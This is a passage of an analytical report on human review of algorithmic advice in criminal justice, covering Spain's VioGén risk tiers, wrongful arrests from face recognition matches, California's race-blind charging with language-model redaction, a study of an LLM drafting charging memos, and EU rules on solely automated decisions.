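The government announced the overhaul in January 2025, after The New York Times and others had questioned the system's effectiveness (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The most visible change was to abolish the lowest of the five risk levels, *no apreciado*, which meant that police had detected no particular risk. The ministry acknowledged that some women at this level had later suffered serious attacks. Everyone in the system is now rated at least low risk, which the ministry defines relative to other victims of abuse rather than, as before, to the general population.

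Officers must now tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and keep proof that they did. This should help with the problem Eticas found. It also lets her correct a mistake or mention something the form missed, which could lead an officer to raise the level.

Police must also keep some cases under supervision for at least three months before closing them, including any rated medium risk or higher in the previous three months. This again delays the withdrawal of protection. Officers can still raise the system's risk rating but not lower it.

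El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model makes the risk algorithms more accurate. No independent evaluation of VioGén 2 or court ruling on its scores appears to have come out by early October 2026. An agreement published in the official gazette in March 2026 (BOE, 2026) only restates that the scores are meant to match police protection to the risk and to inform the other authorities involved.

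Future figures for low-risk women will not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because the new "low" level includes the old lowest level. If the two old groups were equally large and nothing else changed, the share of low-risk women who report being harmed again would fall from 14% to 11% even though no attacks had been prevented. To show a real improvement, the ministry would have to compare the new group with the two old groups combined. It would also have to publish how often officers raise each level and what happens to the women whose level they raise.

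## Face recognition matches and arrest

Many American police departments let officers use face recognition to look for a suspect but forbid them to arrest anyone based on the result alone. Under such a corroboration rule, officers must justify acting on a match but not ignoring one, which is the reverse of a duty to explain overrides. The rule covers arrests, not detention or police protection.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

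An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. This is called the probe image. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photo in a database, such as a region's mugshots or a state's driving licence photos. Each comparison gives a similarity score. An examiner then looks at the highest-scoring photos, in ranked order, and decides whether any of them shows the person in the probe image.

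A similarity score measures how alike two photos are by the software's standards. The probability that they show the same person also depends on how many strangers the software searched and whether the culprit is in the database. Suppose an agency sets a minimum score that only one stranger in 100,000 would reach. When a border officer compares one traveller with one passport, a score that high is strong evidence. But a police search compares an image of the suspect with everybody in the database. The system in St. Louis holds more than 250,000 mugshots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). With 250,000 people in the database, an average of 2.5 strangers would reach the minimum per search.

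The table assumes that the culprit is in the database half the time and, when he is, reaches the minimum score in 90% of searches. Overall, 45% of searches therefore find the culprit.

| People in the database | Strangers above the minimum, on average | Chance of at least one | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 82% |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 15% |
| 10 million | 100 | Almost certain | 0.4% |

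A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but even if the largest one always did, the last figure would only rise to 0.9%. Examiners can do better than these averages by starting at the top of the list, because a true match usually scores higher than a stranger. But the larger the database, the more its best-scoring stranger looks like the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the database, the top candidate is always innocent.

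False-match rates depend on the software and the photo. The Post reports that the software was nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but that no one has independently tested searches as police usually run them, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups.

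### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A loss-prevention contractor gave police the security video, and an examiner for the state police used face recognition software to search for the man's face. WXYZ, a local television station, reported that the image used for the search was grainy. The software returned hundreds of photos, and the examiner picked Robert Williams's driving licence photo. She later testified that she had "loved" the match in his facial hair and the thickness of his lips.

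Detroit police put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to the contractor, who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams, and a detective then applied for an arrest warrant. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective left out facts and so misled the magistrate who approved it, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The prosecutor later dropped the case.

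The case against Williams rested entirely on one blurry video, even though the case had passed an algorithm, a trained examiner, a witness and a magistrate. The examiner could expect the detective to investigate further, and the state police still say they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads. The detective treated the examiner's choice as a reason to hold a line-up. The witness, a contractor, could only compare Williams's photo with the video that had led to its selection, and the magistrate had only the detective's account.

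Even a witness who saw the culprit in person can add little evidence when the candidate closely resembles the culprit. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that the software may select someone so similar that many people could not tell the two apart. Suppose a candidate has a 15% chance of being the culprit, as in the middle row of the table, and the witness would pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked raises the candidate's probability of guilt to 51%. If he looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick him 50% of the time even if he were innocent, the probability rises only to 17%. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues on this basis that further investigative steps can make an unreliable match worse.

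### Can a person catch a false match?

Williams's examiner was supposed to check the software's result. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin tested how well such a check works. They asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The label moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale.

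The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before they called two faces the same, but not how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. This change resembles the moving cut-offs in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, except that these volunteers had nothing to lose by disagreeing. Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, although the volunteers trusted people less. A detective who hears that a colleague has confirmed a match may therefore be as biased as one who hears it from the software.

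In five later experiments by Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023), people compared faces with the help of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. They were more accurate with its help than without it, but less accurate than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions.

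These volunteers compared two faces at a time, which is probably easier than choosing from a list. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, people given candidate lists from a passport database made mistakes in more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. The order of a list can also mislead experts. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match when the print appeared at the top of the list.

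Training and selection should therefore help, but looking again at the same two photos is a weak safeguard against automation bias. Other kinds of evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect in another city, don't depend on anyone's ability to compare faces.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The new police rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detectives may request a face recognition search only for a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, which excludes shoplifting cases like the one against Williams. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. European law has a comparable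 two-person check for some biometric matches.

The corroboration rule requires "additional independent reliable evidence" for any arrest or warrant request. A match combined with a line-up identification is not enough. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match already connects the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the contractor. The officer who presents the photos must not know which one shows the suspect, must show them one by one, and must not use a photo that came from the face search.

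Detectives record their further evidence on a form with boxes for a DNA match, fingerprints, phone records, social media records and witness statements, and blank lines for anything else. Two commanders must then approve or deny the arrest. Like any checklist, the form doesn't show how good the evidence is, but a commander can ask to see a witness's statement or the laboratory report, which makes the evidence easier to check than a Kentucky judge's claim of "flight risk".

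The lead report must go with any warrant request. It discloses the probe image, any enhancements and anything that makes the image less reliable. It also gives the number and dates of the person's other photos in the database. If the database holds five photos of a man and the search returned only the oldest, a magistrate would have reason to ask why. The report includes a warning that every match is false when the culprit's photo is not in the database.

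Breaking these rules counts as major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal, so an officer who cares only about keeping her job has reason to hesitate before acting on a match. The rules can also delay the arrest of a guilty person. If a robbery victim got a good look at the robber and a search finds the right man, police may still have to leave him free until they find other evidence.

The department also had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead, using records from February 2017 to August 2023. Auditors had to identify the independent evidence in each case and notify the prosecutor if there was none, though the agreement did not require them to publish the results. Detectives who use the technology had to complete training within a year, including on its lower accuracy for people with darker skin. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement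 and the city may not weaken these protections.

Police must tell their civilian oversight board each week how many searches they ran and how many produced leads. The number of leads that detectives then dropped for lack of other evidence would be more useful. If they almost never dropped one, the board would have reason to suspect that the form was no longer a real check.

### Departments that ignored their own rule

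Many police departments have written rules against relying on a face recognition match alone, but officers have often broken them. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition, of which 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 of those lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

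Those 15 departments are 65% of the ones with usable records. The share of arrests may be different, because one such arrest was enough to count a department. Departments that keep good records and share them may also be more careful than the rest. The investigation is strong evidence that "lead only" rules often fail, but it doesn't show how often officers break them.

The St. Louis policy warned that face recognition results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", and the case of Christopher Gatlin shows how officers can appear to comply. A detective investigating an assault on a security guard searched with a blurry image of a man whose hood and mask hid part of his face. Gatlin was among the candidates. Eight months after the attack, officers showed photos to the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of it. He first put Gatlin's photo aside and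 pointed to another man. A detective kept prompting him until he picked Gatlin, and then had him sign.

Police now had a witness, so the match was no longer the "sole basis" for an arrest. But the victim's statement was their only other evidence, and they had steered the victim towards the match. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Detroit's new line-up rules would have barred the officers from showing the victim any photos.

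In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four arrests made without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor replied that he trusted officers to use "common sense". Florence police pursued Alain Vizcay Osorio, though it is unclear whether his case was among the four. A detective searched for the face of a man who had tried to cash a suspicious cheque in August 2024 and concluded that the man was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective attributed the identification to "investigative tools" in a sworn complaint that did not mention face recognition. Police in Florida arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska on the day of the cheque incident.

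Under Florence's own policy, as under the model policy of the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a match was not probable cause. The rule had little effect because the detective applied it himself, and nobody who read his complaint could tell that the rule was relevant.

Two neighbouring police forces in North Dakota responded differently to the same face recognition match. Police were investigating bank thefts in Fargo and West Fargo, and the match was to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police declined to seek charges because they had no corroboration, according to the lawsuit described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

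Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that West Fargo had a policy against relying on a face recognition match alone. The comparison with Fargo suggests that such a rule can work, although one case cannot show that the policy caused the different outcome. In March 2026, Fargo's police and city government acknowledged investigative errors. By November, the police were denying wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face recognition software.

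In 2023, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger because of a face recognition match, despite strong evidence against it. A casino's system had identified Killinger as a man the casino had banned, but he carried several identity documents in his own name. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the motor vehicle department to get them. The officer's supervisor told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the department had no policy on the technology. The officer testified in January 2026 that the match had needed corroboration and had none.

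### The right face and the wrong man

Even a correct match may not identify the culprit. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. He was the man in the bank's video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. In Jacksonville, police searched with photos that a man had sent to an undercover officer posing as a child. The software correctly identified the person in the photos, a supermarket manager, but somebody else had taken them from the internet to impersonate him. A judge approved the warrant and prosecutors advanced the case, as The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports.

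Checking the time on the bank's video, or who controlled the account that sent the photos, probably would have prevented the arrests, but a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented either one.

### What judges have required

Detroit's current policy is stricter than what one federal judge thought the Constitution required, because it would not allow an arrest on the evidence police had against Porcha Woodruff. Police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a line-up in which the victim picked her. In August 2025 the judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*).

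Osorio, whose case involved no line-up, had more success. In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge saw "good reason" to think a full account of the identification would have led to the warrant being refused. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge assumed for this ruling that Osorio's allegations are true.

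A judge can apply a corroboration rule only if police disclose the face recognition search. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* describes a Cleveland murder case in which such a search produced photos of several people, but police did not tell the judge who approved a search of Qeyeon Tolbert's home that they had used face recognition. The trial judge excluded the evidence found in the home, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 and told the trial court to determine whether police had made deliberate or reckless false statements.

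### The case for using it

Police value face recognition most when nobody can name the offender. In 2019 New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, wrote in The New York Times that detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018, received possible matches in 1,851 cases and made 998 arrests. Nearly three quarters of the searches produced no possible match, so examiners evidently did not always put forward a name. The figures do not show how many of those arrested were guilty, or how many the police would have caught anyway.

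Police also credit the technology with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Federal investigators gathered phone locations, social media posts and other evidence as well, as a corroboration rule is meant to ensure, and won more than 1,200 convictions.

A face recognition search can also clear a suspect. Florida prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with killing a friend in a car crash, although he insisted he had been the passenger. The New York Times reported in 2022 that his lawyer had used face recognition to find a passer-by who appeared briefly in police video and had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat. Prosecutors then dropped the charges.

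Supporters can also point to the small number of known mistakes, though that number leaves out any that nobody traced to the software. The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16 by September 2026. Both counts are small even compared with New York's 998 arrests in one year. But the Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) examined more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that many defendants never learned of the search. An innocent defendant who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would probably not be counted either.

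Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* attributes the problem to police practice, not the technology. The Miami and West Fargo cases support this view. But police practice and the technology are harder to separate when software searches millions of faces, finds the stranger who looks most like the suspect, and shows that person to officers who are bad at telling similar faces apart.

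### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify on the street. An officer points a phone at a person, and the app compares the person's face with photos in several federal databases. These encounters can lead to civil immigration detention, not criminal charges. Illinois and Chicago allege that officers have used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

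Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had indicated that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, "including a birth certificate", if the app identifies the person as an alien. Laperruque (2025), in *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger*, points out that the Department of Homeland Security's own policy forbids treating a match as a definitive identification for enforcement. Thompson's account is second-hand, and the instruction may be narrower than he described. If his account is accurate, the instruction reverses a corroboration rule, because an officer could act on a match despite holding evidence against it.

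The Department of Homeland Security replied that the app respects constitutional rights, uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. A high threshold reduces false matches, but the same article puts the app's database at about 200 million photos. If a search covered all of them, and one stranger's photo in 100 million reached the threshold, it would return two strangers on average. The app reportedly gave two different wrong names for a woman officers had detained in a raid. In its reported reply, the department also did not say what an officer should do with a valid birth certificate.

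Illinois and Chicago sued the department on 12 January 2026, arguing that it had exceeded its legal powers by using tools built for the border on city streets (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*). Their complaint describes agents stopping a 16-year-old on a bicycle who said he was a citizen but did not have his school ID with him. One agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" Three days after the suit, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to ban the app except at official border crossings.

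In February 2026, a federal judge in Oregon issued a preliminary injunction over immigration arrests without warrants. He found that officers had probably failed to assess whether each person was likely to escape before officers could get a warrant, as Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports. Face recognition came up in the case, but the judge paid more attention to Elite, an app that maps people with some link to the immigration system. An officer testified that Elite's leads were generally "not accurate".

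ICE wants to give its face recognition technology to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Some officers presumably work for departments that treat a match as only a lead, and they would need to know which rule applies when a match on the phone contradicts a birth certificate.

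## Blind first review and language models in American charging decisions

California prosecutors decide twice whether to charge a suspect, and they must explain any difference between the two decisions. They make the first decision after software has removed references to race from the police report, and the second after reading the full file. The software doesn't recommend a decision, so the duty to explain cannot push prosecutors towards a machine's recommendation. Companies have also begun to sell American prosecutors software that drafts charges using large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text.

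### Explaining a change of mind

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) added section 741 to the Penal Code, which since January 2025 has required prosecutors to begin with a race-blind review. In this review, a prosecutor who does not know the redacted facts decides only whether the suspect should face any charge. In the full review, the prosecutor considers all the available evidence and chooses the individual charges. If the full review reverses the blind decision, in either direction, the case record must show the change and the reason for it.

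The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require the same prosecutor to carry out both reviews. Otherwise, a reversal might mean only that two people disagreed. If the prosecutor leaves between the two, a colleague has to start again with the redacted report.

Suppose a redacted report describes a man walking out of a shop with a jacket he has not paid for, and the prosecutor records that he should be charged. She then watches the shop's video, sees him turn back towards the till, and drops the case. She has to explain the reversal, and can do so easily. But if she instead decides, after reading the full file, to bring a serious charge rather than a minor one, she owes no explanation, because she did not choose between them in the blind review. This record would therefore not show racial bias in the severity of charges.

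Offices may let prosecutors pick a reason from a list, provided the list includes an "other" option with space to write. The guidelines suggest reasons such as a video that revealed a legal defence or the victim's wishes. These are more informative than a Kentucky judge's "flight risk", but a prosecutor unknowingly influenced by race could still sincerely choose one of them.

A comparison of many cases might expose such a pattern, and counties must collect data for researchers. However, the guidelines list the suspect's race only among the data on changed decisions and failed reviews. Suppose a county decided not to charge 1,000 suspects after blind review, then charged 100 of them after all, 60 of whom were Black. If 600 of the 1,000 were Black, the county reversed 10% of its decisions for both Black suspects and others. If 300 were Black, it reversed 20% for Black suspects and about 6%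 for others. A county that kept only the listed data could not tell which of these had happened.

Anyone may ask for the explanation of a reversal, but only after sentencing or the dismissal of all charges. A defendant whose prosecutor at first saw no case against him would therefore learn this too late to use it in plea negotiations. Prosecutors can also withhold some legal work product.

The law lets offices exempt homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and physical confrontations caught on video. They may also exempt cases that depend on interviews with children or with several victims or defendants, financial cases with too many documents to redact, and public integrity cases. Cases that prosecutors helped to investigate and cases that came through a grand jury can be exempted too. Offices can exclude other classes of crime, but must keep a public list with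 reasons. Many of these exemptions are practical, since a prosecutor who has advised the detectives already knows who the suspect is. Exempting gang crimes is harder to justify, because race could easily influence a prosecutor's view of who belongs to a gang.

### How software hides race, and what it misses

State law requires offices to remove stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour. A simple word search will not do this reliably, because "Will" may be a name or a verb, and "black" may describe a suspect or his car.

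The Computational Policy Lab, a university research group, built its first redaction tool in 2019 from fixed text patterns and a program that recognises names. The tool had to be adjusted to each police force's reports, which is impractical in a state with about 600 law enforcement agencies. Its successor, bc2, uses language models instead. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how it works. One program turns the report into plain text, including scanned pages. GPT-4.1 then finds the narrative and, in a separate step, replaces names and other clues with labels such as "[Victim 3]". If the new text differs too much from the original apart from these replacements, the software rejects it and tries again.

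The researchers, who developed bc2, tested it on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions and counted a report as a failure if the tool missed even one item. Of the narratives, 3.3% still broke the state's rules. Counting missed places, which bc2 also tries to hide, raises the figure to 6.7%. An earlier version had failed on 30%, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male. The researchers fixed these problems and measured the improvement on the same reports, so the new rate may be somewhat too low. A stronger language model did most of the checking, with corrections based on a human review of 103 documents.

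Prosecutors' offices reported a much lower failure rate of 0.698%. But that figure appears to include 93,091 Los Angeles cases in the denominator, although the published table gives no failures of any kind for that county. Without Los Angeles, the offices' counts imply a rate of about 1.6%. Prosecutors may also overlook a missed name, or notice it and carry on.

Even perfect redaction leaves clues to race. Walia and colleagues had another language model rate clues such as clothing, vehicles and neighbourhoods in 1,445 reports, and used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. The table shows how often the prediction would correctly identify which of two reports from the same county is about a white person when the other is about a non-white person, which guessing would get right half the time.

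| Information available | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| After the redactions that state law requires | 70% |
| After bc2's redactions | 63% |
| County, alleged offence and basic features of the report | 53% |

The tool therefore removes about 43% of the avoidable signal that the state's rules leave behind, mainly by hiding locations. The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* had claimed that its pilot tool obscured race "close to the theoretical limit". The gap between 63% and 53% suggests that the newer tool, at least, is still some distance from that limit. Experienced prosecutors might be better or worse than software at guessing race from what remains.

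A prosecutor may need a witness's exact words even if the dialect suggests the speaker's race, so removing more clues is not always better. Blinding could also fail even with perfect redaction. If most people arrested in a county belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may imagine every anonymous suspect as a member of it and treat them all more harshly.

### Which counties comply, and what it costs

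In early 2025, Walia and colleagues asked all 58 county prosecutors how they were applying the law. Twenty-nine used bc2, 17 used other methods, five were not complying and seven did not reply. Los Angeles planned to start around the beginning of March 2025, two months late (Katz 2025, *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*). The San Bernardino County District Attorney built its own system after concluding that an outside academic tool did not appear to comply with data-security law.

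Seventeen of the offices using bc2 later supplied figures for 2025. They completed 119,030 blind reviews, nearly half of them in Los Angeles. Los Angeles completed a review in 63% of the cases it referred, and the other 16 offices in 85%. Prosecutors could not proceed with the review in some 8,000 cases. The most common explanation, given in about 3,700 of them, was that the prosecutor already knew the case or had seen identifying details. Redaction software cannot prevent this if the prosecutor has already dealt with the suspect.

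San Luis Obispo reported three failures in 10,737 cases, while Calaveras completed fewer than half of its 903. San Luis Obispo may organise the work unusually well, or its prosecutors may be less inclined to record a failure. The figure alone does not show which, and override rates have the same limitation.

Money was the main obstacle. Poggio (2025) reports in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that San Francisco's district attorney estimated her office would need $1.4 million and about seven more staff. The lab gives its software away, but some case-management companies charge to connect it, and offices need people to run the process.

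Blind review also takes time. Redaction takes only a minute or two, but district attorneys using the lab's tool gave Poggio an anecdotal estimate that they spent about 20% longer on each case. If a case normally took half an hour, Contra Costa's 14,967 reviews would have taken its prosecutors about 1,500 extra hours in 2025. Delay matters most for people in custody, because California generally requires a first court hearing within 48 hours of arrest, and prosecutors now have to fit both reviews into that time.

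The counties won a partial victory in August 2026, when the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026) found by six votes to none that the state must reimburse local prosecutors for the new work from July 2023. Forty-five district attorneys supported reimbursement. The decision weakens cost as an excuse for not complying. But it does not cover answering public requests for the records, or blind reviews for offences that the law lets offices exempt, so a county that wanted to include gang crimes would have to pay for those reviews itself.

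### No clear effect on charging yet

Yolo County adopted blind review in 2021, before the law required it. Poggio reports that a study of the county's data found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. The district attorney, Jeff Reisig, called this "great news", but it does not show that blind review changed anything. Yolo's prosecutors may never have been biased, blind review may have removed a bias they once had, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Walia and colleagues describe the wider evidence on racial bias in charging as mixed, and hiding race can do little good in an office with little bias.

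A randomised trial should provide better evidence. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind review or the ordinary procedure. They calculated that the trial would have an 81% chance of detecting an effect if prosecutors charged Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often than others and blind review removed nine tenths of that gap. It could easily miss a smaller effect. In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that they had recently concluded a randomised trial, presumably this one, but gave no results.

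The trial will also measure whether blind review makes prosecutors harsher overall, perhaps because they feel less empathy for someone whose name they don't know. Prosecutors may also choose blind decisions that they are unlikely to have to reverse. Suppose a prosecutor finds a redacted report too weak to justify a charge, but knows that video usually strengthens such cases and that she ends up charging in 70% of them. If she records her actual opinion, she will have to explain a reversal 70% of the time, compared with 30% if she records "charge". Her blind decision would then be a forecast of her final one, and we would learn little about the influence of race by comparing the two.

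If charging decisions change, the trial will not show which part of the procedure changed them. Prosecutors in the blind group see a redacted report, decide twice and explain reversals, while those in the other group do none of these things. To separate the effect of redaction from the rest, the trial would need a third group that also decided twice and had to explain reversals, but read the unredacted report both times.

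Some public defenders doubt that any of this addresses the main problem. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases prosecutors receive already come from overpoliced neighbourhoods. Blind review cannot correct an unfair arrest if the police report makes it look justified. Some defenders also want prosecutors to consider race as a reason for leniency, which prosecutors cannot do if they don't know the suspect's race.

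### A language model that usually recommended prosecution

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, published in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested a language model as an adviser on charging. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos based on 20 real police reports about shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to distribute. They varied the suspect's name and race, the amount of detail in the instructions, and whether the model was asked to assist a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. They also wrote a second version of each report with a clear legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police.

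The researchers had expected the recommendations to differ by race. They found no stark difference, but the model recommended prosecution in most cases, even when it was supposed to be helping the defence and when there was little evidence of a crime. It also did so despite clear violations of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. If police find pills in an unlawful search of a bag, a court will usually exclude them, and the prosecutor may have no other evidence for a drug charge.

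Recommendations to prosecute are better evidence of a problem when they come from the flawed reports than from the originals. A lawyer should at least hesitate over an obvious constitutional violation, but recommending prosecution is not a mistake if the original report describes a strong case. Accuracy figures could hide the same weakness. In an office where 90 of every 100 suspects deserve a charge, software that always recommended prosecution would be 90% accurate but wrong about all ten people who should go free.

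The study used only 20 reports, in two versions each, although the model wrote an average of at least 3,500 memos per version. The memos show how consistently the model responded to those reports, but not how it would respond to a burglary or an assault. They also do not show how often a prosecutor would have followed the advice. Real prosecutors can also watch video, call a witness or consult a colleague.

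GPT-3.5-Turbo is also several generations old, so the results do not measure the error rate of the models that companies sell in late 2026. Pulvino and colleagues accept that newer models probably reason better, but argue that these models will have their own biases and may be more likely to infer race from a name. An office could redact the report before giving it to a model, but the model could still use the clues that survive redaction.

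It is unclear how many American prosecutors' offices use language models to help decide whom to charge. Pulvino and colleagues write that some offices already use AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence. The district attorney's office in Montgomery County, Texas, has assigned experienced prosecutors to explore uses of AI and develop safeguards. ProsecutionAI advertises software that "prepares a first draft of potential charges" and turns a day's work into an hour, though the advertisement does not show that anyone uses it. Such software in practice recommends charges if it drafts them before the prosecutor has decided what to charge, but not if the prosecutor has already chosen.

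### Who should go first?

A prosecutor who reads a finished memo in favour of charging may anchor on it, as Wu and Lin found with recommended sentences in Shanghai. California's procedure avoids this by having her commit to a view before anything else can influence her. But it may anchor her to the police account, since the blind review can rest entirely on the officer's narrative. If body-camera footage later contradicts the officer, she has already recorded that the suspect should be charged and must explain any change to that decision.

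An office could adapt this procedure to a language model, much as Wu and Lin propose for judges. The prosecutor would read the file and record a provisional decision, then see the model's memo, and explain her final decision if it differed from her provisional one. This would reverse the pressure that a duty to explain overrides creates. Suppose she would decline to charge on her own, and the model recommends charging:

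| Her final decision | If she must explain overriding the model | If she must explain changing her own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | No explanation | Explanation |
| Decline to charge | Explanation | No explanation |

The rule in the last column makes following the model more work than resisting it, so it could also discourage the prosecutor from accepting good advice. That risk seems small when the advice points to something she can check. If she had planned to charge and the memo identified an unlawful search, she could explain her change of mind in a sentence.

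This arrangement is largely untested in charging. The randomised trial of blind review varies whether prosecutors begin with a redacted report, but no machine recommends a decision in either group. Researchers could test the arrangement by giving prosecutors the same files and memos, some with deliberate mistakes, and randomly varying whether they see the memo before or after making a provisional decision. They could then count how many of the mistakes each group accepted.

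The main practical objection to deciding first is that it gives up much of the time the software is supposed to save. A prosecutor cannot turn a day's work into an hour if she has to read the whole file before opening the memo. An office that bought the software because it had too many cases will be tempted to let her read the memo first.

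## Legal duties of human review in Europe, Britain and the United States

Most laws on machine advice in criminal justice require a person to make the final decision, but they do not specify whether that person should read the file or the advice first. They also rarely require officials to explain why they followed or rejected the advice. A Wisconsin court has come closest to requiring this, but its rule applies to judges who use a score, not to those who reject one.

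### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive governs how police and prosecutors use personal data, and member states had until May 2018 to write it into national law. Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can permit such decisions by law, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention. The article does not require officials to give reasons for overriding a machine's recommendation or for following it.

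The protection depends on the word "solely". If any official's signature were enough, an agency could avoid the ban by having somebody approve every recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this reading, the applicant could not get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA would claim that it had made no decision.

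The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not cover criminal investigations. But Article 11 has similar wording, so a defence lawyer could argue that a risk score is the real decision when a judge draws strongly on it. The lawyer would then have to prove that the judge relied on the score. A high agreement rate would not be enough, because a judge can often agree with a tool without seeing its advice, as in Dane County.

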